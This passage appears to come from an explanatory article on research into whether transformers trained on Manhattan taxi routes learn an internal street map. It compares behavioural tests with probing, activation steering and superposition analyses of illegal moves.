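In a random walk, the destination is wherever the walk ends. These rides wander and loop, but they cover parts of the street network that an efficient driver would never need.

### Legal moves and fragile routes

All three models did well on ordinary tests. Their top prediction was a legal move almost 100% of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, they produced routes that followed real streets all the way to the destination between 96% and 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

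The researchers then introduced detours, replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones while making sure that the taxi could still reach its destination. The table also includes a linear probe for the taxi's current intersection, which scored 10% on an untrained network:

| Training rides | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 1% detours | Valid rides, 75% detours |
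|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The 69% success rate overstates how well the model handles detours. Shortest-path rides average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of rides would contain one. Since 31% of the rides failed, a single detour was probably enough to make nearly every affected ride fail.

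The random-walk model was much more robust, but it also failed the compression test half the time. When detours used the model's lowest-ranked legal move, only 51% of its rides succeeded at the 75% detour rate.

These scores depend on the 1% threshold for counting a move as allowed. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it to 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression precision rose to 0.79 while both of its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher. At 0.0001%, compression precision reached 0.99 but distinction recall fell to 0.11. The model looks worse at 1% than at 0.01%, but no threshold they tried gave perfect scores on every measure.

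### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues asked each model for rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then used an algorithm to draw a map on which those rides would be possible. The algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets, and draws each real street that a ride follows. When a model moves in a direction where no street exists, the algorithm adds one, connecting it to whichever intersection within a set distance, such as half a mile, lets the ride continue longest.

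Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map had some streets that were labeled "northwest" but ran east, and others that would have needed bridges over the streets around them. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides onto any map that met its constraints.

A model with a perfect map might make occasional mistakes, and each could add a false street to the map drawn from its rides. Vafa and colleagues therefore took correct rides and changed the direction of a random move in 20% of them, matching the random-walk model's share of invalid rides. The map drawn from these altered rides was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's rides.

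That control makes isolated slips an unlikely explanation, but it does not test for a temporary loss of position. Suppose the taxi is on the Upper West Side but the model's activations represent it as being in Chelsea. The model might then make several moves in a row that would be legal in Chelsea, and the algorithm would have to add nonexistent streets to fit them. A map drawn from rides alone cannot distinguish a model with a wrong map from one that has a correct map but has temporarily lost track of the taxi's position.

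### Finding the intersections

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas looked for the map inside the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For every intersection $v$, they averaged the activations from training rides at the moment the taxi was there, giving $c_v$, and subtracted the average over all intersections:

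$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}$$

The vector $u_v$ is the model's direction for that intersection. To decode a new activation, they picked the intersection whose average was nearest. At layer 18, this gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time on new rides. Accuracy was at least 90% for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections those rides visited, and the lowest for any intersection was 77.8%.

The directions also reflect geography. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections left out of its training with an $R^2$ of 0.988 for each. With an untrained network, the $R^2$ was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. The researchers did not test whether the model uses these coordinates.

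To test whether it uses the intersection directions, they moved the taxi's encoded position. Take two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. From $X$ the taxi might have to go east, and from $T$ south. The researchers gave the model a ride that had just reached $X$ and edited the activation $x$ at layer 11:

$$x' = x + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

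The edit succeeds if the model's next move is south. For 99.3% of the 4,202 testable intersections, the edit succeeded in at least one situation. This standard is lenient because each intersection had about six situations. On a sample of 200 situations, edits using directions for random intersections succeeded 8% of the time, and at that rate chance alone could produce at least one success for up to about 39% of intersections. A stricter test gives more convincing evidence, since the edit succeeded in more than half of the situations for 94.0% of intersections. On the sample of 200, the edit succeeded 93% of the time, and without an edit the model never made the target move.

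Directions from a trained linear probe did worse in the same test, succeeding at most 59% of the time. A direction that is good for reading information is not always good for changing it, as in the Othello variant where only edits from an encoding model worked.

### Finding the streets

A map has to specify which intersections are connected as well as where they are. The intersection directions contain part of the information about connections. Beckmann and colleagues used the logit lens described for Leela to pass each intersection's average activation at layer 31 straight to the model's output stage. For 99.4% of intersections, the moves with a probability above 1% were exactly the legal ones.

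Knowing that a street leads north is not enough to tell where it ends, so the researchers ran two more tests. In a steering test, they added an intersection's direction to otherwise averaged activations, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most at the next step. The correct neighbor ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%.

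The researchers trained one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions. Given an activation from an ordinary ride, the probe for "north" had to predict the direction $u_v$ of the intersection that a move north would reach. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the targets.

The probing score may be partly due to Manhattan's regular layout. A probe that learned to shift a position about one block north would often find the right neighbor, even if the model had no separate record of that street. A useful baseline would decode the taxi's coordinates and pick the nearest intersection in the direction of the move. This objection applies less to the steering test because the model's own layers compute the next position, but steering works less well in other taxi models that appear to represent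 the streets accurately.

### Position and direction to the goal

The model relies on the positions it encoded at earlier moves instead of recomputing its position from the start of the ride after every move. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing position information from all the earlier moves cut decoding accuracy for the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping that information for the last six moves restored accuracy to 91.7%. Removing the same number of random dimensions had no effect.

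To reach a destination, the model also needs to know which way to go. Beckmann and colleagues found what they call a goal compass, a plane in the residual stream where the angle encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. They sorted activations into 16 groups by that direction. If group $k$ has direction $\alpha_k$ and average activation $m_k$, the plane's two axes are

$$e_1 = \sum_k m_k \cos\alpha_k, \qquad e_2 = \sum_k m_k \sin\alpha_k$$

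The angle in this plane gave the direction to the destination with a median error of 18.1 degrees on new rides. When the researchers set the angle, the taxi followed the chosen direction over 12 moves, also with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the plane, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane did not change that share. The model therefore uses largely separate information to stay on the streets and to choose which streets to take.

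Another intervention made the model take shorter routes, which its training never rewarded. The researchers found a direction that controls how much the taxi wanders and subtracted it at every move. Rides that ended at their destination had been 3.72 times as long as the shortest path on average, and the subtraction reduced this to 1.26 times. 88.6% of rides still ended at their destination, down from 94.7%. Such efficient routes would be hard to explain if the model had memorized only typical sequences of moves.

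### How superposition causes illegal moves

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the tangled drawing to superposition rather than to an inaccurate map. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons, where 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". This saves space, but if neuron 3 becomes slightly active while the network represents a cat, the activity also partly matches the patterns for "chair" and "bread".

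The taxi model's 4,516 intersection directions vary almost entirely within 244 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbor's. Scale every direction to length 1, and write the activation as a signal of strength $w$ for the true intersection $T$ plus interference $\varepsilon$:

$$x = w\,u_T + \varepsilon$$

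A wrong intersection $n$, at an angle $\theta_n$ from the true one, gets a higher reading than $T$ when

$$(u_n - u_T)\cdot\varepsilon > w\,(1 - \cos\theta_n)$$

In their repair experiments, the researchers restored weak signals to a strength of 509. At that strength, it takes interference of about 170 for a typical nearest neighbor to outscore the correct intersection, and 468 for an almost unrelated direction with a cosine of 0.08 to do so. If the signal falls to 171, interference of 157 is enough for the almost unrelated direction. A disturbance that could have confused the taxi's position only with a very similar intersection when the signal was strong can then place it somewhere entirely different.

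Many of the model's confusions between intersections are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for their own set of legal moves than to the average for any other set. If the model confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next move is still legal, and the positions encoded earlier in the ride can correct the error. In their later work on Othello, Vafa and colleagues treated this kind of grouping as evidence against a world model, but the taxi model also tells the grouped intersections apart.

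The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet this description, because training rides end a median of 9 moves from where they begin. The start and end points that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map were a median of 32 moves apart. When Beckmann and colleagues generated rides between such points, 5.4% of positions met the description, and 57% of the illegal moves occurred at those positions.

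These rides also failed less often than you would expect from the tangled map. The model reached its destination on 81% of them and made an illegal move on 8.5%. The rest stayed on real streets but did not arrive, often because they reached the model's limit of 99 moves.

### Causing and repairing the errors

Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal moves by what the activations looked like just before each one. They then removed the interference at layer 18, leaving the signal for the true intersection in place, and measured how much of the probability of an illegal move disappeared:

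| State of the position signal | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A similar wrong intersection is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but others interfere | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to stop the ride is active, with heavy interference | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picked one anyway.

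The researchers also produced the errors on purpose. They took 400 healthy activations from late in a ride and added the direction for a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. The model's top choice became illegal in 18% to 48% of cases, depending on how strongly they added the direction. Every one of these illegal moves would have been legal at the added intersection. This is strong evidence that many illegal moves come from a correct rule applied at the wrong place.

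Detours cause the same problem indirectly. A single forced move did not weaken the position signal. But the legal move that the model ranks lowest usually leads away from the destination, so repeated detours leave the taxi far from its goal late in the ride.

Finally, the researchers added the direction for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under the hardest detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. (The 63.1% comes from a larger sample than the original 51%.) The repair thus eliminated about two thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only about a quarter of the failures under detours. Some detour failures are of a different kind, with the model stopping in the wrong place in about 11% of rides. A stronger repair might do better, but so far a weak position signal explains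 the illegal moves better than the detour failures as a whole.

### Why the compression score falls

A low compression score does not necessarily mean that the model fails to recognize when two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the intersection at the end of both routes in 146 pairs. It was correct for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test.

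They then took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination, which leaves the taxi's position the same but makes the rest of the ride longer:

| Moves to the destination | Median length of the continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

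Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both routes decoded to the correct intersection in 419 of 420 cases. Longer continuations give the model more chances to fail, but length alone doesn't explain the drop, since the continuations in the last three rows are almost equally long.

The test is as strict here as it was for Othello. Each of the 30 continuations has 85 moves, so about 2,550 moves have to pass. If each move had an independent 0.07% chance of failing, the score would be about 0.17.

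These results weaken the case that a low score means the model failed to recognize the intersection, but they do not show that it treats the two routes as equivalent. The decoder picks out only what the routes' activations have in common, and the model can still respond to differences between the routes many moves later. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model's continuations depend on the route it took to the intersection. A higher score is also hard to interpret, because a smaller taxi model scored 0.404 very early in training, when it stayed on real streets in only 1.8% of rides.

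### Shortest-path models and better-trained models

The detailed reanalysis covers only the random-walk model, which was already the best of the three. When Beckmann and colleagues applied their main measures to the other two models, the results mostly supported the original conclusion. They could decode only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-path model, and 17.1% in the model trained on noisy shortest paths. Moving the encoded position worked in more than half of the situations for only 14.9% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 16.9% in the noisy one. Both models did have a working goal compass, which may help explain how they find efficient routes without an accurate map.

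These low decoding figures are partly due to the method. On the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, while comparing activations with averages was right only 53.9% of the time. Vafa and colleagues had also found that a probe works well on this model. But the probe's directions succeeded in moving the taxi in only 20.5% of situations, compared with 35.5% for the averages. The model's activations clearly contain the position, but the evidence that the model uses it is weak.

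*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found the same pattern in new models trained on the shortest-path rides. Position probes on these models were 93% to 97% accurate, but compression stayed between 0.11 and 0.14, and about 30% of rides failed with 1% detours. Training the models to predict several moves ahead improved these scores only slightly.

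The training rides therefore seem to matter a lot. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* suggests that exploration favors general maps. One model trained on exploration combined spatial information into a coordinate system and stopped relying on the earlier direction words by its middle layers. Models trained on goal-directed routes kept relying on those words in every layer. This is probably because a model trained only on efficient routes can often predict the next move without learning where the other streets lead.

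The amount of training may matter too. Vafa and colleagues trained the random-walk model on each ride once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the same rides six times because performance was still improving after one pass. When random detours replaced 75% of moves, the smaller model trained with ordinary next-token prediction succeeded on 85% of rides, compared with 74% for the original model. A model also trained to predict its own next activation from the current one and the next move succeeded on 95%, and its drawn map had only scattered, mostly local errors. This added objective suits a map because the next intersection depends only on the current intersection and the move.

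In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, the smaller model with ordinary training did better than the large one under detours (77.5% against 63.1%) and lost track of its position about a third as often, although moving its encoded position worked for slightly fewer intersections. This supports their claim that having a good map and reliably tracking position on it are separate abilities.

### Does the method flatter the map?

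Beckmann and colleagues used the taxi's true position to compute every intersection direction. They also averaged over many rides, which removes much of the interference that affects the model on any single ride. The recovered map therefore shows what the model has stored, as measured under favorable conditions, and may be cleaner than anything the model uses at a given moment.

Their street tests also cover only streets that exist, so a map drawn from them can have gaps but cannot contain a false street. The drawing by Vafa and colleagues was designed to expose false streets. The test of legal moves partly makes up for this, since the model would have failed it by giving more than a 1% probability to a nonexistent exit.

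Supervision cannot easily explain the results of the interventions. The researchers chose the directions without using the model's errors, yet moving the encoded position changed the next move as predicted, and adding a wrong intersection produced moves that were legal at that intersection. The evidence for an accurate map of intersections and exits is therefore strong. It is somewhat weaker for the connections between intersections, because the two tests recovered 76.6% and 89.2% of them, and some of that accuracy may come from the probe.

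### Two definitions of recovery

The two teams also define recovering the map differently. For Vafa and colleagues, a model has recovered the map only if, after every possible route, it allows exactly the continuations that the streets allow. Beckmann and colleagues, following Shea and Williams, require the model to have and use an internal structure that matches the streets. The random-walk model fails the behavioral definition but meets the structural one, if some missing connections are allowed.

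The behavioral definition is the right one for deciding whether to rely on a system, because an accurate map in the model's activations doesn't help a passenger if the route is impossible to drive. The definition also applies to models whose activations are secret, and it doesn't depend on the choice of decoder. However, it can't always distinguish a model with no map from one with a false map or one that sometimes loses track of its position, because all three can produce the same illegal move.

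The structural definition can distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues defined world models by their internals partly because debates about world models are usually about how a system works and whether its good performance will carry over to new situations. They also allow for a local world model, which explains a network's outputs only in some situations. The taxi model fits this description because its map is a good guide on ordinary rides and a less reliable one on long rides. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues objected that a model's internal mechanisms may not reflect how it behaves on new data. The taxi model's mechanisms did help explain its behavior on new data, but researchers needed the behavioral tests first to know where to look.

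The choice of definition also affects how one would try to fix the model. If it had learned false streets, it would need to learn the street network again. If it has the right streets but loses track of its position far from the destination, it may only need training on that situation, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such rides to its training data.
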